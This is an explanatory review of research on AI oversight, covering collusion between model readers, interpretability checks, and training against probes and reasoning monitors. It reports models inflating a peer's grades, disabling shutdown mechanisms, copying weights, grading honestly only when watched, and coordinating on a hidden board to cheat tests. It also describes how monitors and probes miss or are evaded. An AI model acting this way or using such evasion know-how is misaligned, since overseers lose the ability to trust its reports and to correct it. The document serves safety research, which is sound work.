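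Models also judge work more leniently when it appears to be their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models rate the risk or correctness of an action that appeared either in a fresh conversation, as something to review, or in the model's own earlier turn, with the rating requested as a follow-up. In one setting, placing the code in the monitor's own earlier turn made it five times as likely to approve code that implemented a malicious instruction hidden in its files. Telling the model that it had written the action had little effect by itself, and giving it more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

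The result looks like collusion between a model and itself, but Khullar and colleagues think it probably has a different cause. It also shows that tests can overstate a monitor's reliability, because the bias was strongest when a model rated an action it had just produced and often vanished on stored examples from other sources, which developers usually use to test monitors. This is a reason for caution about asking a target model about its own conduct in the same conversation.

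### A copy or an unrelated reader

The evidence on shared mistakes favours an unrelated reader, but a copy or close relative of the target seems to be better at reading its activations. In experiments by Li and colleagues, explainers did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's. The team also found that a copy could match a lookup of the nearest labelled feature with only 0.8% of the training data.

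The copy is limited because it has learned the same things as the target. If the target doesn't recognise that a piece of code opens a security hole, its activations may contain nothing about the hole, and a copy reading them has no additional knowledge that would help identify it. An unrelated model might notice the hole by reading the code.

Using one model to read an activation and another to check the resulting text reduces the conflict. Only the first model needs to be able to process the target's activations. A copy of the target can write the explanation, and an unrelated model can then compare it with the transcript and the target's later behaviour.

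An unrelated checker can even afford to be worse. When two checkers have different miss rates, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one checker misses 10% of bad cases. If a second checker from the same family also misses 10%, and their errors have the correlation of 0.53 reported in *SynthAVE*, both miss 5.8% of bad cases. With a second checker from another family and a correlation of 0.34, fewer go undetected as long as that checker misses less than about 18% on its own. These correlations come from product labels, so the exact threshold won't carry over to interpretability outputs, but a moderately weaker checker from another family can be the better choice.

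This division of labour doesn't help if the copy leaves something out, because the unrelated checker never receives the activation. Bersia and Gaintseva's results with oracles suggest that a copy from before the suspect training may be a better writer than a current one. A company could also run a second tool of a different kind, such as a probe, on the same activation, so that at least one check wouldn't depend on what the copy wrote.

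### The collusion argument

Collusion would be worse than shared error because models could conceal exactly what an overseer most wants to know. For it to defeat a chain of model readers, four things have to be true together:

1. The model that writes the explanation knows something the overseer would act on.
2. The writer and the checker both have reason to withhold it.
3. The checker can use a text that tells the overseer nothing.
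4. No independent check covers the same claim.

If all four hold, the scores stay high and the overseer learns nothing. None is absurd, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Whether a model can collude depends partly on what it knows. A verbalizer copied from the target starts with what the target has learned, which is how one NLA could mention reward-model biases that its training text never described. Models can also hold information that they don't report. Some oracles failed to name a hidden word that was still present in their own activations, but this was a side effect of training, and it is generous to say that they knew the word. A verbalizer that receives a single activation will often have nothing to conceal, because the activation may contain few specific facts. Collusion is more plausible for an investigator agent that has read a whole transcript.

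Until 2026, the idea that models might have reason to withhold findings about other models was mostly speculation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in scenarios where doing an assigned task properly would lead to the shutdown of another model, the peer. In one scenario, a model grades 20 of its peer's answers, which deserve a failing score. Under company policy, agents that score below a threshold will be shut down. The model receives no instructions about protecting the peer, and it learns of their past cooperation from a stored memory.

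All eight models sometimes protected the peer by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Rates reached 99% in some conditions and were higher for peers with a record of cooperation. Some models also graded honestly when told that people were watching and leniently when told that nobody was. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, sometimes arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Open refusal disrupts the task but isn't collusion, because the overseer finds out.

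Shared error doesn't easily explain grades that depend on who is watching, since a blind spot should affect grades no matter who is watching. These grades are therefore the study's best evidence for something like a motive, though it is unclear what the motive is. Kahn lists the researchers' possible explanations, including role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real preference for preservation.

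*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the experiment on five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 points. It also replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in that test protected people about as much as they protected AI systems. This counts against solidarity among AI systems, but it is still a problem for an overseer, because a judge that shields colleagues in general will also shield a target model.

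The original scenarios couldn't show whether a model was loyal to its own family in particular or to any fellow agent. According to the supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the two agents share a family name by default, so a Gemini model evaluates "Gemini Agent 2". In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) compared families directly by measuring whether five models behaved as if another model's welfare mattered, for example by supporting a subagent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more for models in their own families than for other models. The researchers call this behaviour "apparent regard" because it could have other causes.

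Models may collude without caring about each other if they want the same outcome. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR (2026), which investigated the incident with Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents used the board to help each other cheat on a test and worked together to deceive the program that scored them. A passage quoted in the discussion of that report describes one agent that judged another's activity malicious and declined to take part. Quietly withdrawing does not end a conspiracy, though a single dissenter can end one by reporting what it has seen.

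These cases differ greatly from an interpretability chain. The models in the peer studies had information that a low grade meant shutdown. A judge that receives one paragraph about one activation has no information about what will happen to the target, and a reconstructor only turns text into numbers. Collusion is much more plausible when an agent has information that it is auditing a model before release, particularly a close relative.

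A checker may be able to use a text that tells the overseer nothing. This could happen if a verbalizer and its reconstructor shared a private code, although tests that swapped the reconstructors of released NLAs found little sign of such codes. In a 2025 laboratory experiment, models that labeled features could mislead an overseer model about those features while their labels still scored well.

A colluding judge could recognise the problem from the transcript and pass a vague explanation anyway, without needing a secret code. An honest checker could also pass a bad explanation because it was deceived. *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024) had models of that period write justifications for wrong answers to exam questions. Every model that read them was significantly misled, and more capable ones resisted only slightly better. Those models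 are long out of date, but because a dishonest writer might still fool an honest checker, the third premise is less important than it looks.

**Whether any independent check covers the claim** is the premise developers can control most. Researchers have already used training data as an independent check when explaining Opus 4.6's replies in Russian and its repeated error about a triangle's area, and no reader could have altered that data. But such evidence exists mainly for claims about behaviour or training. If an explanation leaves out an intention the target has never acted on, there may be no record to compare it with.

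The premises also aren't independent. A company that saves effort by using copies of one model for every role makes most of them more likely to hold, because the writer has more of the target's knowledge, the checker may be more sympathetic, and a shared convention is easier to learn. None of the studies above shows all four premises holding together in an interpretability chain without researchers arranging it. When two readers miss the same thing, correlated error is a more likely explanation than collusion, because it needs only the ordinary similarity between models that Kohli and others have already measured.

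### What the safeguards protect against

The usual recommendation is to use unrelated models as writer and checker. This reduces family favouritism and ensures that the two did not train together. Its benefit for shared errors is limited because errors still correlate at about 0.34 between families. Its effect on collusion is uncertain because the models in the replication also protected human colleagues, so an unrelated judge may still be lenient. Not telling the judge the consequences of a grade would address that leniency more directly and requires no extra resources.

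Models from different makers can still be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judge model favoured a student model trained on another model's text. The bias averaged 19.3% when either the judge or the model that wrote the text had inherited from the other, and the student had learned from the same instructions. It was 8.9% when the judge and the writer belonged to the same series of models, and 2.8% when they came from different series in one family.

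This matters for NLAs because many of them learn from summaries that Claude wrote. A Claude judge that grades an NLA for Qwen may be grading its own family's way of describing text, even though Qwen is from a different family. The effect evidently has limits, since Zhang and Turner used Claude both to write the summaries and to judge the finished explanations, and the judge still found few of the claims plausible. Checking claims against a text leaves little room for stylistic preference. For more subjective judgments, it would be safer to have different model families write the training summaries and grade the results.

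A third model can paraphrase the explanation before the checker receives it. This can remove hidden messages that depend on wording, but not codes made of false statements, and it can't restore anything the writer left out. Paraphrasing might also reduce favouritism by making the text less familiar to the judge, if Awuni and colleagues are right about predictability. The paraphraser would have to come from outside the judge's model family, because one from inside it could make the text more familiar. Paraphrasers also introduce their own mistakes, so auditors should keep the original for comparison.

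Tests on activations could in principle catch collusion that leaves no trace in the text. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) examined how well this works in committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some members had secret instructions to push the group toward a particular option. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote, so a monitor that read only the discussion had little evidence to find.

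Earlier probes had separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But in those tests every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents who received the same instructions and refused. One published type of probe failed to distinguish the refusers from the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46, about chance. A new probe trained with refusers scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the agents' context.

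They then gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instructions were removed. Used as an alarm, it caught 45% of collusion attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of groups that weren't colluding. If 10 of 10,000 groups were colluding, it would catch four or five and raise about 100 false alarms.

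Probes did much better when the researchers trained the goal into the agents' weights and did not mention it in the prompt. They reached an AUROC of 0.995, even though they had been trained only on agents with instructions. This case is closer to what an auditor would fear, a misaligned judge that nobody had told to collude. However, the score may partly reflect other traces of that training, and the agents were a committee voting on a hiring case, not an interpretability chain. To test whether such a probe would work on a judge or a verbalizer, researchers would have to build some that collude and some that have the same opportunity but do not.

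## What happens when a reader's score becomes a training target

A reader with blind spots can still be useful, because most of what it passes is fine. This can change once a company trains a model on the reader's verdicts. Suppose a coding model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task. It rigs the check in 200 of them and works honestly in 800, of which 80 succeed. A probe flags 180 of the rigged attempts and none of the honest ones. Of the 100 attempts that pass the check unflagged, 80 are honest.

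The company now rewards every unflagged pass. This makes honest solutions more common, but it also encourages whatever the 20 undetected rigged attempts have in common. If that is easier to learn than solving the task, a later batch of 1,000 might contain 120 honest passes and 300 rigged ones that the probe doesn't flag. Only 29% of unflagged passes would then be honest, even with the probe's weights unchanged, because training has made the kind of cheating it misses more common.

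This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The probe raises fewer alarms whether the model stops cheating or cheats in ways the probe can't detect. Telling these apart requires evidence that wasn't used in training.

### Where the pressure falls

Training can put pressure on the model that writes explanations, on the reader or on the target model.

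| What training changes | What can go wrong | How researchers could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The writer | It earns a higher score without its text becoming more informative | An audit that was not part of the reward shows no improvement |
| The reader | It adapts to one writer, or finds a shortcut to a low training loss | A separately trained reader does much worse on the same material |
| The target | It loses information, represents it in a form the reader misses, or misbehaves in ways that score well | Its behaviour doesn't improve with its score, or a probe fitted to its current activations finds what the old one missed |

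Ordinary NLA training changes the writer (the verbalizer) and the reader (the reconstructor) together and leaves the target model unchanged. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* measured how much this joint training inflated the score in the synthetic experiments where private codes formed. The verbalizer's explanations scored 0.17 to 0.38 higher with the reconstructor it had trained with than with an independent one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

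### Paying the verbalizer for grounded claims

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer for grounded claims. One trained it on the best-scoring of several sampled explanations, and the other used reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, but neither measurably changed the share of specific claims that the claim-flipping audit counted as grounded. That share was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after training on the best-scoring explanations and 2.0% after reinforcement learning, with the differences within the margin of error.

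The reward was calculated clause by clause, and the verbalizer controls where its clauses begin and end. Suppose only one of an explanation's four clauses affects the reconstruction, so 25% of them count as grounded. If the verbalizer merges all four into one, that clause affects the reconstruction and the share rises to 100%, although the claims haven't changed. The changes Dingeto found in the text were of this kind. They didn't affect the audit because it tested individual claims, regardless of how the sentences were arranged.

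### Activations that collapse or drift

Another option is to train the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. Dingeto found that this destroys information. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for a story's setting and one for an object in it, and the reconstructor recovers only the setting. A story with a lantern gives (0.6, 0.8) and one with a mirror gives (0.6, −0.8), but the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0) for both. Training the activations to match shrinks the second number to zero. The reconstruction is then perfect, but no reader can tell from the activation which object is in the story.

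Dingeto calls this representation collapse, and it happened at every training strength tested. The target predicted text as well as before, so the usual measure of a language model's quality did not reveal the collapse. Newly fitted probes were also less accurate, which indicates that the information was lost rather than moved.

Probes can also fail when nobody is training against them. As the small synthetic models continued their ordinary training, probes fitted to earlier versions fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. Here the information was still present, but the activations now represented it differently. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and used about 7,000 pairs of activations to fit a conversion:

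$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + b$$

The matrix *A* and the list of numbers *b* are chosen to make the match as close as possible. The old probe regained its accuracy on the converted activations in all nine cases tested, including some with separately trained models. Only rotating the activations recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so their directions had also stretched or shrunk relative to each other.

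The conversion requires a saved copy of the old model but no labelled examples, which is useful when the probe detects something rare, such as sabotage. According to Dingeto, Duan (2026) found the same drift and a similar repair in models with two billion and seven billion parameters. A company that monitors a model during training therefore has to keep recalibrating its probes, or it may assume the model is behaving well when an outdated probe has failed to detect a problem.

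### RECAP: training the target to stay readable

Dingeto's own remedy also trains the target, but towards facts from outside the model. It is called RECAP, for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". Small linear classifiers, called heads, receive the target's activation at one layer and predict chosen facts about the text. The target and the heads train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\, y\big)$$

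The first term is the target's ordinary loss for predicting text, and the second is the heads' error. *θ* is the target's weights, *φ* the heads' weights, *h* the activation and *y* the correct facts, while *w* sets how much the second term counts. The target can't reduce the heads' error by discarding the facts, although it could do so to match its own reconstruction. The heads also adapt as the target changes, but they could adapt too closely, so Dingeto measured success only with new probes fitted afterwards.

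In the synthetic stories, the chosen facts included a character's name, the place and an object. New probes recovered them perfectly in all five runs. Prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability. Explanations from new NLAs trained on these targets included the correct facts almost every time, with no private codes. They still contained invented details about later parts of the story, which the activation could not contain.

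Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a real language model, on 500 million tokens of text. One set of heads had to detect which of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens.

| Result on Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a new probe for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by a new verbalizer that were true | 6% | 44% |
| AUROC of a new probe for telling the verbalizer's true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |
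| AUROC for the same task when false claims were chosen to preserve the reconstruction score | 0.51 | 0.95 |

With 64 words, the model's token-prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats, too small a change to distinguish from zero. With 512 words it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, so the correct token typically got 13% to 18% less probability. In an early version with 512 words, the heads that served as readers learned a shortcut. Most words are absent from any short passage, so the heads achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a test with a new probe showed that nothing had become readable. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this.

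The verbalizer benefited much less than the probe. More than half of the words it stated were still false, and neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. RECAP therefore does more to make explanations easier to check than to make them reliable. It also helps only with the chosen facts, since for words outside the chosen set, the probe was no better at catching false claims than it was without RECAP.

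The effect also fades if training continues without the heads. After Dingeto removed them, the AUROC for the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level without RECAP. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. Companies usually train a model in several stages, so they would have to use the heads in every stage to keep the effect.

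Qwen3.5-27B has about 170 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M and is itself far smaller than the leading models. Nobody has shown that the penalty stays small at that scale. Another problem would remain at any scale, because a program can check whether a word occurred in a passage but not whether a model intends to deceive. Developers could train heads on planted intentions, but, as with activation oracles, they would be unsure whether the result extends to intentions nobody planted. In the experiment, the model stored even the words more than it used them, since altering them in the activation barely changed what it did.

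### Models trained against monitors of their reasoning

More evidence about training pressure comes from written reasoning, which monitors can check without an interpretability tool. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving while its reasoning looks innocent. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started from a model with this problem. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs that passed the tests it could see without alerting a monitor. By the end of that training, 86% of its programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of these.

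A model's reasoning can become less useful to a monitor even when training involves no monitor and never grades the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with faulty rewards that depended only on their outputs. In one task, the models compared two responses that people liked equally and earned more for preferring the one by Gemini. They learned to prefer it while their reasoning continued to discuss the task as stated. Across this and two other tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward.

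Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from the training records what the reward was really encouraging, then added that description to the prompts during training. The models began to mention the true reward in their reasoning, and the two measures of monitorability rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. The researchers didn't need to know the reward's flaw in advance.

Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output that followed. For each prompt *x*, they sampled several pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*, and gave pair *i* the reward

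$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

Here |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the output's length. Suppose there are two samples, and a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other sample's. The average is 0.5, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the reasoning is so generic that the program is equally likely after either sample's, the bracket is 0. The training concentrated on the least informative reasoning. It also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from giving old phrases new private meanings.

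After this training, the share of programs that cheated fell from 86% to 27%, and the monitor caught 37% of those that still cheated while wrongly flagging about 4% of the rest. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the catch rate to only 3.9%, so length did not explain the improvement. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 55% of the programs that cheated but wrongly flagged 20% of those that didn't. The monitor still missed most cheating under the full method, and Anwar and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

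The method also made activation probes better at predicting from unfinished reasoning whether a model's answer would be safe, even though no probe had supplied the reward. Predictions improved on three sets of harmful requests. On one set, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe cases rose from 71% to 80%. This is encouraging for auditors because it suggests that training can make a model easier to monitor while the reader that checks the result is kept out of the reward.

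A small amount of pressure may do little harm. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded some models' reasoning during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid grading reasoning. Redwood Research reviewed the investigation and concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

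When monitoring gets worse, developers need a way to find where it failed. A monitor can miss cases because it is weak or because the reasoning omits the plan, and a better monitor would fix only the first problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions, with an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

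### Models trained against probes

The effect of training against probes depends heavily on how the training uses them. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Wehner and Fritz trained models to be less toxic and found that the original probes remained useful after training on preferences between responses. Other training methods made the original probes less reliable, but newly fitted probes were consistently highly accurate. Toxicity is easy to detect in a model's output, so this was a mild test.

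*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied harmfulness and dishonesty in open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were trained with probes as the only signal for good behaviour, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless requests. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them completely but still helped with harmful requests. Harmful help fell substantially when the researchers updated the probes after every training step, and Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

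Probes fitted after the training worked about as well as probes fitted to the original models. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before the training. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The researchers fitted and tested these probes on the same kind of data as in training, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar forms of deception.

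Training against harmfulness also produced unintended behaviour. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, and many other responses were incoherent. A probe can be used to penalise activations that represent harm, but it doesn't specify a good answer. Responses stayed coherent after the honesty training.

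### Whether interpretability signals belong in training

Some safety researchers call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", a phrase from a 2025 post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. They want to reserve interpretability for testing. A developer that trains only on behaviour can still examine the model's reasoning and internals for signs that the good behaviour is superficial. If it also trains on the internals and those signs disappear, it may have no independent way to find out why.

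The objection is partly about how companies behave. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published in February 2026, argues that developers will assume a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Developers would find it hard to give up a method that appears to eliminate reward hacking, even if no detector was good enough to confirm that the hacking had stopped.

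Nanda replies that all training optimises an imperfect substitute for what developers want, and that whether internals are a worse substitute than behaviour is a question for experiments. Internals might even be better for some purposes, such as rewarding a model for acting well for the right reasons and not because it recognises a test. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough as a test to be worth keeping out of training. That doubt fits the uneven results of tools for detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. But it also weakens the case for training on those tools, because a reward based on an unreliable reader reinforces whatever behaviour the reader mistakenly scores well.

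Goodfire's *Intentional design* argues for a more ambitious use of interpretability, predicting what a model would learn from each training example and changing the lesson beforehand rather than penalising a bad thought after it appears. But this depends on the tools capturing everything that matters, and sparse autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained. The model could still learn whatever the tools miss without anyone noticing.

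*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026) credits Daniel Kokotajlo with a narrower rule, that developers may train on a measure if they keep other, uncorrelated measures for checking. The post argues that this is easier with probes than with monitors of reasoning, because developers can fit new probes to other layers and data, whereas no monitor of a model's reasoning will find a plan the model has stopped writing down. In one of its examples, Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for correcting its false claims. They applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained, so changes in the latter's activations could not affect the reward. The trained model made 58% fewer false claims when it ran with the probes, and the probes still worked on it after training.

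Nanda worries that repeatedly refitting a probe and training against it will eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, he thinks researchers can still fit a new one later. In the 2026 experiments on harmfulness and honesty, however, models evaded the fixed probes, and updating the probes improved behaviour without making the models unreadable. Those runs were short and the models small, so the results don't rule out his concern about much heavier training. He also says it is unknown whether training against a probe would damage other tools, such as activation oracles.

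Kokotajlo's rule requires keeping a second reader out of training, but this isn't enough. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does this for written reasoning, using one monitor for the reward and three others for evaluation. Training removes the cases that the first reader catches and leaves those it misses, which a second reader with correlated errors is also likely to miss. For the two checkers with a correlation of 0.5, the second one's miss rate would rise from 10% to 55% on the remaining cases. Before training begins, a developer should therefore test the held-out reader on cases that the training reader missed.
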